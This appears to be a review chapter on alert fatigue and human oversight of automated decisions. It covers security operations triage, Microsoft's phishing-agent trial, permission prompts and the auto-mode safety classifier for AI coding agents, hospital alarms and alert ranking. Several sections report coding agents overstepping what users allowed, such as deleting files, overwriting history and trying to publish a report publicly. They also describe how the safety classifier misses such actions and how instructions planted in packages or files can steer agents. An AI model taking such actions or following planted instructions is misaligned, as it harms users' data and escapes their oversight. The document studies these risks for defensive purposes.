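Analysts also find it hard to explain how they tell the cases apart. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of one centre real alerts from their own queue. The employees judged 83% of the cases correctly but rarely gave a correct justification. If this holds more widely, a colleague who reads the closing note will often be unable to tell whether a correct dismissal was well reasoned or lucky.

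### True alerts at Target

In late 2013, attackers stole data on as many as 110 million customers of the US retailer Target, including details of 40 million payment cards. Target's security software had raised several alerts about the attack. The following timeline comes from *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), which the US Senate Commerce Committee's majority staff compiled from press reports and outside analyses before Target had finished its own investigation.

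| Date in 2013 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 November | Attackers enter Target's network |
| 15–28 November | They try out card-stealing software on a few tills |
| Around 28 November | Symantec antivirus software detects malicious activity on a server |
| 30 November | Most tills are infected. Attackers install software to send out the stolen data, and a detection tool made by FireEye raises an urgent alert |
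| 2–3 December | They update that software twice, causing more FireEye alerts, and data starts to leave |
| 12 December | The US Department of Justice contacts Target |
| 15 December | Target removes most of the malicious software |

Target's staff did not act on the FireEye alerts. They also had not let the tool delete malware automatically, so stopping the theft depended on someone responding.

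There is only thin evidence for the popular explanation that Target failed to act because of the volume of alerts. The committee's staff suggested only that employees might have taken the alert for a false positive if the system raised alerts often, and gave no count. Alahmadi and colleagues write that Target's centre in Bangalore noticed the alert and escalated it to the centre in Minneapolis, which took no action. The alert therefore wasn't lost in Bangalore's queue, although the queue in Minneapolis may have been crowded.

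Because the alert passed from Bangalore to Minneapolis, it is more plausible that responsibility for it was unclear. Once the Bangalore analysts had escalated it, they could reasonably think they had done their part. At Facebook, programmers fixed far more faults when it was obvious who was responsible for fixing them. But the public accounts don't establish who in Minneapolis was responsible for the alert, or whether that person knew they were.

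Some signs point to distrust too. Target had installed the FireEye tool only months earlier, and the alert had the generic name "malware.binary", which gave staff little reason to single it out. Alahmadi and colleagues interpret the decision to disable automatic deletion as a common precaution among teams that don't trust their tools. Target could equally have wanted people to check every alert, since deleting the wrong file might have disrupted its shops.

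Target's finance chief, John Mulligan, told the committee that the company was asking hard questions about "the judgments that were made at that time", according to Advisen's *Target missed chances to prevent massive data breach* (2014). His wording suggests that someone considered the alerts and decided not to act. That would fit distrust better than overload, but it is only one remark, from an executive with an interest in defending the company.

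Two products had also flagged the same server within days, which should have made the warning much more credible. Suppose one alert has a 1% chance of being true, and a second, independent tool flags 90% of infected servers and 1% of healthy ones. If the second tool also flags the server, the chance of infection rises to about 48%. But someone has to notice that the two alerts concern the same machine, and it is not known whether anyone at Target did.

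### Asking a language model about the evidence

Analysts who can consult a language model seem to use it mainly to understand alerts. Singh and colleagues (2025) studied 45 analysts in one working centre for ten months. According to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), the analysts sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4. The largest group of queries, 31%, was about understanding, analysing and generating commands, and 22% were about writing and editing text.

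*A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) describes this use as help with understanding commands, scripts and system data "rather than as a decision authority". According to Conklin and colleagues, Singh and colleagues recommended that such tools present evidence instead of recommendations.

The analysts used the model sparingly, averaging about seven queries each per month. Some became regular users, but 41% of the conversations were one-offs. The analysts' preference for explanations may also reflect how they used the model. They consulted it on demand, and a model working only from what an analyst types in has little basis for a verdict. A newer system that searches the logs itself could provide a verdict.

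### Keeping the draft but changing the verdict

Banstola and colleagues built such a system, the Companion, at the university's centre. Two of the researchers worked there as analysts during the 14-month project. When given an alert, the Companion gathers evidence from the centre's systems, which it can read but not change, and drafts a closing report with a verdict and a recommendation. The researchers compared its drafts with the final reports on 108 alerts that other analysts chose to give the Companion between late April and July 2026.

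Analysts reused at least some of the text in 91% of cases, but kept the verdict in only 67% and the recommendation in 69%. The numbers in the study add up to this breakdown of verdicts:

| Companion's verdict | Analyst closed as benign | Left as uncertain | Closed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Of the 26 uncertain cases that analysts closed as benign, 15 involved alerts about a service that lets outsiders reach a private computer. Analysts knew that students often set up such connections for their own projects. The Companion had no data on how common this was, so it could not resolve alerts that analysts recognised as benign.

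The software company Elastic reports that its AI agents' share of correct verdicts rose from 60% to 92% when it gave them more context, including analysts' reasons for closing similar cases over the previous 30 days. This is a vendor's account of its own system. If "correct" means that analysts agreed with the verdict, showing the agents past decisions would raise the figure even where those decisions were wrong.

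In seven cases at the university, the Companion called an alert malicious and the analyst closed it as benign. Banstola and colleagues considered one of these a clear error by the Companion, which had treated an example of malware in the alert's reference notes as though it were on the computer. They regarded the other six as judgement calls.

Analysts changed 34 verdicts to less serious ones and two to more serious ones, and they never added or strengthened a recommended action. They also accepted all 38 benign verdicts. Those benign verdicts may all have been correct, but nobody independently reinvestigated the alerts, so the results would not show a missed attack.

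Analysts became much more willing to use the Companion once they could easily check its work. The first version reported its findings as text. Even when the text was accurate, analysts hesitated to rely on it, and one repeated every search by hand. The researchers then added screenshots of the original sources, which the language model could not have invented because it produced only text. Analysts used the Companion on three alerts in the four weeks before the change and on 105 in the two months after it.

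The screenshots made the verdicts easier to check but no more accurate. The comparison is only suggestive, because analysts were also getting used to the tool and the researchers were there to help. Three experienced analysts supplied 100 of the 108 cases, and all of them chose which alerts to bring. Acceptance rates may therefore differ considerably for newer staff or for alerts taken at random from the queue.

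### Wrong verdicts that analysts accepted

In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of 25 people who work in security operations, participants said their concern was shifting from false positives to attacks they might miss by relying too much on language models. One safeguard is to have a person review every AI verdict. In *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, a survey by the vendor Prophet Security, 57% of AI users said their organisation required this.

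A randomised trial by Microsoft suggests that such reviews may miss many errors. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested the company's own AI agent for sorting suspicious emails that employees report. Each of 167 professional analysts judged 25 emails. One group saw the agent's verdict and its reasons, with flagged emails first. A control group saw the emails in random order without any mention of AI. (A further group had the sorted queue without the verdicts.)

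The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono changed some of its verdicts and wrote plausible reasons for the new ones. Each analyst's queue contained one harmless email wrongly marked as malicious and one malicious email wrongly marked as harmless. The table shows how often analysts reached the same verdict as the agent.

| Email and agent's verdict | Saw the verdict | Control group |
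|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correctly flagged | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, wrongly flagged | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless, correctly cleared | 86% | 65% |
| Malicious, wrongly cleared | 46% | 17% |

Bono concludes that analysts did not simply approve the agent's malicious verdicts, and the small differences in the top two rows support this. But when the agent had wrongly cleared a malicious email, analysts who saw the verdict missed the email 46% of the time, compared with 17% in the control group. This is strong evidence of automation bias, although queue order may have contributed to the misses, since the cleared emails came last.

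Trusting the agent also had benefits. Analysts who saw its verdicts recognised about four more of the 19 harmless emails it cleared in each queue than the control group did, but they missed 0.29 more malicious emails per queue. Relying on the agent's clearances was therefore worthwhile only if missing a malicious email was less than about 14 times as bad as wrongly flagging a harmless one. The trial's scoring counted it as four times as bad, so analysts had good reason to trust the agent. A company that fears a costly breach might choose a much higher ratio.

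Microsoft's product goes further and closes the emails it judges harmless without showing them to an analyst. Bono supports this, arguing that analysts mostly agree with the agent. In the trial, analysts using the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. Most of that gain comes from skipping the emails judged harmless, and the figure assumes that the agent makes no mistakes.

The trial's results also give an estimate of the benefit of having analysts review the emails the agent clears. If the agent flags 80% of malicious emails and analysts confirm 88% of those, the team catches about 70% of the total. If analysts also reviewed the cleared emails, they would catch just over half of the remaining 20%, raising the total to about 81%.

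If each email took 50 seconds to review, the trial's average, and 12% of reported emails were malicious, as in Microsoft's live sample, the team would spend about an hour on these reviews for each extra malicious email it found. That is a lot of time for a routine scam, but very little for an email like the one that, according to press reports, let attackers steal a refrigeration contractor's password and use it to enter Target's network.

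## Permission prompts from AI coding agents

Unlike most security alerts, a permission prompt from a coding agent appears before the agent acts, so the person who answers it can still prevent any damage. It also interrupts the person's own work, as a drug warning does.

### From proposal to approval

A coding agent is a language model with tools for editing files and running commands on the user's computer. The user describes a task, such as fixing a failing test, and the agent works towards it in steps. If its settings don't already allow a step, the software pauses the agent and displays the command. The user can approve the command, reject it, or approve it and choose "don't ask again" for similar commands. The agent then receives the result and proposes its next step.

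According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for permission by default before every file write and shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). A session can include hundreds of these steps.

Approving a command at a permission prompt corresponds to overriding an alert, and rejecting it corresponds to heeding one. A drug warning identifies a suspected problem, whereas many permission prompts appear only because a command belongs to a broad type. A command that triggers such a prompt is therefore little more likely to be dangerous than the average command.

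### What a 97% approval rate shows

Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This is equivalent to the override rate for drug warnings, and it is just above the highest average that Poly and colleagues found. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex, a habit often called approval fatigue.

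As with drug warnings, the approval rate alone can't establish that. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who judged every prompt correctly would approve 99.9% of them. A 3% rejection rate would then be 30 times what danger alone would justify. Users evidently reject commands for other reasons too, such as the agent misunderstanding the task.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, which suggests that they read plans more closely than commands. But plans also give them more to disagree with, because a misunderstanding is easier to see in a plan than in a single command. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) or chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%). Only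 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence that they are a burden. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. These figures include both sensible and reckless choices. Exempting a command that only formats code saves effort at little risk, but many users had exempted every Python command, which lets the agent do almost anything.

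Developers' own accounts also suggest that many prompts get little attention. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. They may have become desensitised, or learned which requests are harmless. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a settled preference, because they may reflect fatigue. Choosing "Don't ask again" can make an approval given out of fatigue permanent.

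A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code, so reviewing the finished code doesn't make up for approving actions carelessly. In Wu's survey, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference could be due to chance.

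Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more commands.

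### An automated check in the user's place

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes auto mode, the company's alternative to the prompts. Reading and searching files needs no check, and neither does editing files inside the project, where the user can review the changes later. Unless a narrow rule set by the user already allows them, other actions go to a classifier, a language model that allows or blocks them.

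The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also withholds the contents of files and web pages, which may contain instructions planted by an attacker. A quick first pass errs towards blocking, and a slower second pass reconsiders only what the first pass flagged. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission.

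In tests of an early version, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions taken during Anthropic staff's work. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as having the user's consent. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not clearly give permission to overwrite its history.

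Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its paid plans in August 2026. In October, it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

### One dangerous command in each session

The August announcement included an experiment that tested vigilance more directly than approval rates do. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran if they did. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured.

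The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of them blocked, and the other numbers in the table were calculated by subtraction.

| 1,053 dangerous commands | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
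| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding human review to the classifier would have raised the number of commands blocked from 937 (89.0%) to 943 (89.6%). People caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. At their overall catch rate of 13.6%, they would have caught about 16, so the commands that got past the classifier seem to have been harder for people too.

If each session had 50 prompts, the testers would have answered nearly 8,800 prompts for each extra dangerous command they stopped, which would take about 12 hours at five seconds a prompt. A deleted production database can do far more damage than 12 hours of lost work, but real projects probably have far fewer than one dangerous command per session.

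People blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier's blocking rate did not change. Ancker and colleagues found no such general decline in responses to new clinical reminders, but they followed those reminders over months.

However, fatigue during the session can explain only a small part of the failure. If testers had kept blocking 17% of commands throughout, they would have stopped about 179 instead of 143, and still approved more than 870. Most testers either arrived with the habit of clicking through prompts, didn't recognise the danger, or saw no reason to worry about it.

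### How far the result carries

Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, since it published the experiment to justify making its own classifier the default. Its post does not list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious they were or how closely they matched what Anthropic had designed the classifier to block. The experiment also did not measure false alarms, so a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The 0.4% rate of wrong blocks suggests that Anthropic's classifier is much more selective than that, but this figure comes from a separate test.

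The testers had less to lose than ordinary users because they worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. A command that wiped this environment might not have harmed them, so the benefit of checking, *B*, may have been close to zero. In Salerno's survey, 82% of respondents said they were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Some testers may have made the same judgement, although knowing they were being evaluated could also have made them more careful. The 13.6% is therefore a doubtful estimate of how often developers catch dangerous commands in their own work.

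The decline from 17% to 5% could also occur if testers who click quickly block fewer dangerous commands, because they get through more prompts and so make up more of the later results. Anthropic doesn't say that it randomly assigned session length or the position of the dangerous prompt. Suppose half the testers block 34% of dangerous commands at any point in a session and the other half block none. The average early on is 17%. If the second group makes up 85% of those who reach 50 prompts, the average there is about 5%, although nobody has become less careful. Such extreme sorting is unlikely, but a milder version could account for part of the decline.

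The 52 cases from Anthropic's earlier test give a different impression of what people contribute, because people had caught some of these actions in time. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee had rejected the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The classifier missed about one in six of the 52, though with so few cases the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Its most common mistake was about whether the user had consented, which the employees could judge because they knew what they had asked for. Testers who are shown a substituted command have little chance to use that kind of knowledge.

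Anthropic also compared real manually approved and auto mode sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review in May and June 2026. A language model graded 6.3% of the manually approved sessions as containing serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have done different work. The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the auto mode percentage would fall without any reduction in harm.

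People did much better in an independent experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day of everyday tasks, such as messages and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. Yan's figures imply that people who approved each action separately blocked about 60% of the excessive actions, and an automated reviewer blocked about 54%.

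Yan's experiment gave people much more favourable conditions than Anthropic's did. Participants had just practised on examples and saw only 18 prompts, which described the actions in plain language. More than a third of the actions should have been rejected. The two experiments differ in too many ways to identify which of these features mattered, but Yan's result makes it hard to argue that people can't do this job at all.

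### Prompts that do not show consequences

Even an attentive user may be unable to tell from a prompt what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Most described actual harm, such as deleted or overwritten work, and the rest described attacks or weaknesses that could lead to it. The user's review of the agent's actions was a factor in 105 reports. In 80 of them the user had let the agent proceed without asking permission, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a few involved both).

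A prompt to run "python3 setup.py" is short and looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. In another case, a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in a file, and Codex requested permission to run a dense script that checked for the file, made the change and searched for the result. The prompt included an option to stop being asked about the editing command, although the same command can alter other files.

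Uninformative prompts increase the effort of checking, *C*. To judge "python3 setup.py" properly, the user would have to read the script, which could take minutes instead of seconds. Few people will do that hundreds of times a day for a small chance of finding something wrong.

The reports can't show how often prompts fail, because people seldom publish accounts of dangerous commands they stopped. They do show that making people read more carefully would not be enough. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected diffs, which show the exact lines changed in a file, less often approved four risky types of action without close review. Diffs may have given them something concrete to check, or careful people may be more likely to inspect diffs.

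Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that shows users the effects of an agent's commands instead of the commands themselves. It holds the agent's changes in a temporary area, lists the files added, altered or deleted, and leaves the originals alone until the user accepts the changes. In eight of 11 test tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, the changes remained in the temporary area, where the user could still reject them. Undoing a change can't make a leaked password secret again, so YoloFS still asks before an agent reads sensitive files.

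Automated checks can also miss dangerous commands. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on Anthropic's announcement, Willison (2026) agrees that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour, but he points out that the classifier let through 11% of the dangerous commands and asks for more independent confirmation. He imagines a software package whose instructions tell the agent to run an ordinary-looking setup tool that secretly sends out the user's data. He doubts that any version of auto mode could stop this, and a permission prompt would show the user only the same harmless-looking command.

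Anthropic commissioned an outside test of attacks that plant instructions in material the agent reads. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. This is reassuring about the models but weak evidence for auto mode's classifier, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded even with permission checks off. Willison prefers to limit what the agent can reach, so that even a successful attack does little harm.

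### Replacing the prompts or asking better questions

Anthropic's remedy for approval fatigue is to let software make the routine decisions. The main alternative is to keep people deciding but ask them less often and about larger matters. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising an agent wears down the attention and skill that supervision requires. It recommends that the agent finish a logical unit of work and present all the changes together. It also recommends breaks, rotation between tasks, and planting known errors to check whether reviewers are still paying attention, a check similar to Anthropic's experiment.

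The two positions overlap, because Mitchell and colleagues support automated checks for matters that need no judgement, and Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. They differ more over what happens to people who rarely have to decide. Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervisors lose their skill through lack of practice. If so, Anthropic's users will be least prepared for the decisions left to them. This argument comes from a position paper that draws on research about other kinds of automation and does not test its proposals on coding agents. Wu and colleagues cite usage records that suggest a less worrying outcome, in which experienced Claude Code users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often.

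The high rejection rate for plans is the best evidence for asking users about larger decisions. But users can't tell from a plan what the agent will do when something goes wrong. At Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but auto mode blocked the attempt. A user who had carefully read and approved a plan to upload the report would have had no warning that the agent might try to publish it.

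Asking less often may not make people more careful either. Some of Yan's participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then saw an average of 10.9 prompts, compared with 18 for people who were asked about every action, but blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. Yan compared whole designs, so something other than the number of prompts may explain the difference.

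Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, reaches the opposite conclusion, but from a simulation with no human subjects. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a set number of reviews. After that, the chance of a correct review falls by two percentage points with each additional review, down to a minimum of 20%. With that limit set at 25, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the system asked about all 125 actions in the test set. Under the best policy, the system asked about 64% of the actions, and 42% of the dangerous ones got through. Turan acknowledges that this pattern follows from the assumed fatigue.

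Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in the session. If people miss that many when rested, longer rests between prompts can't help much unless the prompts also become more informative or more likely to flag a real danger.

An automated check could improve the second of these by filtering what people see. Suppose agents propose 100,000 actions, 100 of them dangerous, and the classifier makes errors at the rates Anthropic measured for its early version. The table shows what a person would receive under three arrangements.

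| The person reviews | Prompts | Dangerous actions among them | Share that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 100,000 | 100 | 0.1% |
| Actions flagged by the quick first pass | about 8,600 | 93 | 1% |
| Actions still flagged after the second pass | about 480 | 83 | 17% |

With both passes, about one prompt in six is worth rejecting, and the person sees fewer than 1% as many prompts as with neither pass, but 17 dangerous actions never reach them. With the first pass alone, only seven dangerous actions never reach the person, but they have to answer 18 times as many prompts. A tired person could easily miss more than ten dangerous actions among those prompts, which would outweigh the benefit of being shown ten more.

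Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a filter of this kind that an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, built before auto mode existed. A small model automatically approved routine actions about 90% of the time and sent sensitive ones to a person through the company's chat system. The engineer dropped the project when auto mode arrived. Auto mode usually tells the agent to find another approach instead of asking a person, which avoids interrupting the user but loses a chance to find out what the user wanted.

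## Systems that choose which alert a person sees first

Even with a filter like Nuro's, which kept routine actions from reaching people, more alerts may arrive than one person can handle. A system can then influence which ones get attention first. Designers have tried this with a watch that helps nurses sort alarms, a ranked list for people who look for outbreaks in health data, and a voice assistant that chooses its warnings based on what the listener already knows.

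### Bedside alarms and slow responses

A bedside monitor sounds an alarm when a patient's heart rate, breathing or blood oxygen crosses a set limit. The nurse is often in another room and has to walk to the patient to check the alarm.

*Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, 2015) is a study of 36 nurses at a children's hospital in Philadelphia. Researchers filmed the nurses for 210 hours with up to six cameras in patients' rooms, and 5,070 alarms sounded during that time. Reviewers who watched the videos called an alarm actionable if it was correct and led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation. Of the alarms about a patient's condition, 12.9% were actionable in intensive care and 1.0% on a general ward.

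The researchers also timed how long nurses took to enter the room or look in through a door or window. They included only potentially critical alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room, and grouped them by how many non-actionable alarms the same patient had in the previous two hours.

| Unit | Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Alarms timed | Half answered within | 90% answered within |
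|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0 to 29 | 70 | 1.6 minutes | 18.6 minutes |
| Intensive care | 30 to 79 | 122 | 6.3 minutes | 22.5 minutes |
| Intensive care | 80 or more | 27 | 16.0 minutes | 32.0 minutes |
| Ward | 0 to 29 | 159 | 9.8 minutes | 25.0 minutes |
| Ward | 30 to 79 | 211 | 11.6 minutes | 44.6 minutes |
| Ward | 80 or more | 58 | 8.3 minutes | 63.8 minutes |

In intensive care, the median response took ten times as long after 80 or more such alarms as after fewer than 30. On the ward, the median hardly changed, but the slowest responses became much slower. After 80 or more such alarms, one in ten new alarms there went unanswered for over an hour.

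Bonafide and colleagues say alarm fatigue could explain the pattern. But they counted alarms from the same patient, and a nurse who has repeatedly checked a child and found nothing wrong has good reason to expect another harmless alarm. The study was also too small to adjust for the nurses' workload or the patients' illnesses. The researchers chose the top category to capture the 5% of patients with the most alarms, so its figures may come from only a few children.

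In a larger study published in 2017, the team filmed 38 nurses caring for 100 patients over 551 hours, according to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. Only 50 of 11,745 alarms, or about 1 in 235, were actionable, and the adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes, according to *Study: These factors impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms* in Becker's Hospital Review.

Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue* reports that nurses responded fastest when they were early in their shift, had less than a year's experience, had only one patient, had already answered an alarm that needed intervention, or were answering an alarm for a lethal heart rhythm. The list doesn't include a low number of recent non-actionable alarms, so the larger study doesn't clearly confirm the pattern from 2015. It suggests that nurses were already ranking alarms themselves, by the type of alarm and by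 whether earlier ones had needed intervention.

### A watch that shows the patient's condition

Nurses in the first Philadelphia study had little information to help them rank alarms from a distance. Most alarms about a patient's condition also sent a text message to the nurse's phone, but the message gave only the room number and the word "monitor".

McFarlane, Doig and colleagues (2018), in *Faster clinical response to the onset of adverse events*, tested a smartwatch that gave nurses more information about each alarm. It vibrated when an alarm sounded and showed the patient, the room, the type of alarm and the patient's current vital signs. The nurse could silence the alarm for 5 or 15 minutes, go to the patient, or carry on with other work. The watch passed on every alarm, and the nurse decided how to rank them.

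Sixteen nurses worked in teams of four in a simulated 20-bed hospital unit, where each cared for five mannequins. Each nurse worked one 90-minute session with the watch and one without it, and half the teams used it first. Each nurse received 30 alarms per session, three of which were important. The researchers measured how long nurses took to reach the bedside.

| Median time to reach the bedside | Without the watch | With the watch |
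|---|---|---|
| Important alarms | 8.12 minutes | 3.27 minutes |
| Other alarms | 3.62 minutes | 1.58 minutes |

McFarlane and colleagues describe the response to important alarms as 148% faster, meaning that response time fell by 60%. They attribute this to quicker checking. If each check takes one minute and three of 30 alarms matter, a nurse spends ten minutes checking for each important alarm found. A glance at the watch took two or three seconds, which cuts those ten minutes to about 30 seconds.

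But the evidence that nurses became better at choosing between alarms is weak, because they also reached the unimportant alarms in less than half the time and made about as many visits to patients as before. (The two rows of the table aren't comparable, because the important alarms came at different points in the scenario.) The watch may have helped mainly by telling nurses promptly that something had happened and where. A plain phone message might have achieved part of that, but the nurses without the watch had only the sound of the bedside devices.

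Four of the 16 nurses were slower with the watch, including three of the four who had been fastest without it. The researchers suggest that the watch disrupted their existing strategies. Chance could produce the same pattern, because each average is based on only three alarms, and nurses who were fast by luck in one session would tend to be slower in the other.

The experiment found no harm to the nurses' other work, such as answering patients' requests. But it lasted only one session per condition, and nurses may pay less attention to a watch that vibrates 20 times an hour after wearing it for a month. Some of the researchers worked for Philips, which makes patient monitors, or for another medical technology company.

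### A ranked list in place of thresholds

A system can also rank alerts itself, as Joshi, Gormley and colleagues (2025) describe in *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System*. They work with Delphi, a research group at Carnegie Mellon University that collects US county, state and national figures on cases, hospitalisations and deaths. Up to five million data points a day need monitoring. Reviewers look for signs of an outbreak and for data errors, such as a sudden jump caused by a change in how hospitals report.

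The group had tried threshold alerts, which fired tens of thousands of times a day, whenever a value was unusually far from its recent average. When a batch was dull, reviewers couldn't tell whether the day was calm or the threshold was badly set. They abandoned the alerts and spent 120 weeks browsing charts by hand, often guided by intuition or the news.

The new system scores each data point by how far it is from the value expected for its series, then sorts the series by score. The invented example below uses a simplified score, which is the difference between the reported and expected values divided by the usual variation.

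| Place | Expected cases | Usual variation | Reported cases | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large city | 1,000 | 100 | 1,250 | 2.5 |
| Small county | 4 | 2 | 14 | 5 |

With a threshold of 2, both places would set off alerts that look equally urgent. The ranked list puts the county first. Reviewers start at the top and stop when the remaining items no longer seem worth their time, so nobody has to choose a threshold in advance.

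The score measures how unexpected the data are, though, not how much harm they indicate. The city has 250 unexpected cases and the county has ten. Under the time-budget rule from primary care, a reviewer would also consider how much good an early response could do in each place. Delphi leaves that judgement to its reviewers, who can open a row to see the data over time, compare it with neighbouring areas, and record the event's type and severity.

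Three reviewers worked on the project, and the evaluation ran for three months while the group added filters, summary maps and a display of how each score had changed. Joshi and colleagues found that reviewers recorded 54 times as many events per minute as before. Reviewers recorded up to 49 events in a session, compared with one or two under the old system.

This gain was measured against browsing by hand, not against the threshold alerts, although the paper's summary describes it as a gain over "traditional alert-based methods". The gain over a ranked list without the new screens was only about fivefold. Some of the improvement came from easier record-keeping, since one reviewer said that the earlier tools had made them spend time scrolling, sorting and documenting. Reviewers could also mark a row as a "non-event", and it is unclear whether the speed figure excludes those rows.

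Reviewers generally spent longer on each row as the group added features, and they corrected none of their records during the three months, so the higher speed didn't come from careless reading. But they could correct only the records of events they had found. Nobody counted the events they missed, so the evaluation didn't measure what share of important events the list brought to their attention. That share has probably risen, because reviewers used to record so few events, but it could still be low.

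### An assistant that leaves out what the listener knows

An alert may give new information to one person but not to another. In *Must AI Spell It Out?*, Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) tested an assistant that takes this into account. Their 114 participants monitored four simulated delivery drones on a screen of 24 changing numbers, such as battery level, altitude and wind speed, and had to click any number that became critical. The screen did not highlight these problems, but an assistant announced some of them aloud.

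Each scene had three or four problems, and the assistant had less than 16 seconds to speak, which was not enough time to describe them all in full. Before each scene, participants received a briefing on either roughly 75% or roughly 30% of the coming problems.

For 56 participants, the assistant announced each problem in full, in order of onset, until it ran out of time. The other 58 had an assistant controlled by a planner, which decided what to announce, when, and in how much detail. The planner models how a listener combines a message with prior knowledge. In simplified form, it scores a message as

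value = log(chance that the listener identifies the right problem) − cost of the speaking time

Suppose the assistant can say "battery", which takes two units of time, or "drone 1, battery low", which takes three. A message's value is the log of the chance that the listener understands it, minus 0.5 for each unit of time. A listener whose briefing mentioned drone 1's battery has an 85% chance of understanding the short message, so its value is log(0.85) − 1.0, or about −1.16. The full message has a value of −1.5, so the short one is better. A listener with no briefing has only a 25% chance of picking the right drone out of four, which lowers the short message's value to about −2.39 and makes the full one better.

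The actual planner compares whole sequences of alerts, because time spent on one problem leaves less for the next. In one scene from the experiment, the two assistants used their time as follows.

| Problem, in order of onset | In the briefing | Full alerts in order | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone 1, battery | Yes | Named in full | "Battery" |
| Drone 3, wind speed | Yes | Named in full | Not mentioned |
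| Drone 3, distance | No | Not mentioned | Named in full |
| Drone 4, altitude | Yes | Not mentioned | "Altitude" |

The assistant that gave full alerts used nearly all its time on two problems participants already expected, which left time only for a beep. The planner named the one unexpected problem and gave reminders of two others.

| Share of problems detected | Planner | Full alerts in order |
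|---|---|---|
| All scenes | 85.8% | 78.5% |
| Scenes with most problems in the briefing | 85.7% | 82.4% |
| Scenes with few problems in the briefing | 86.0% | 74.5% |

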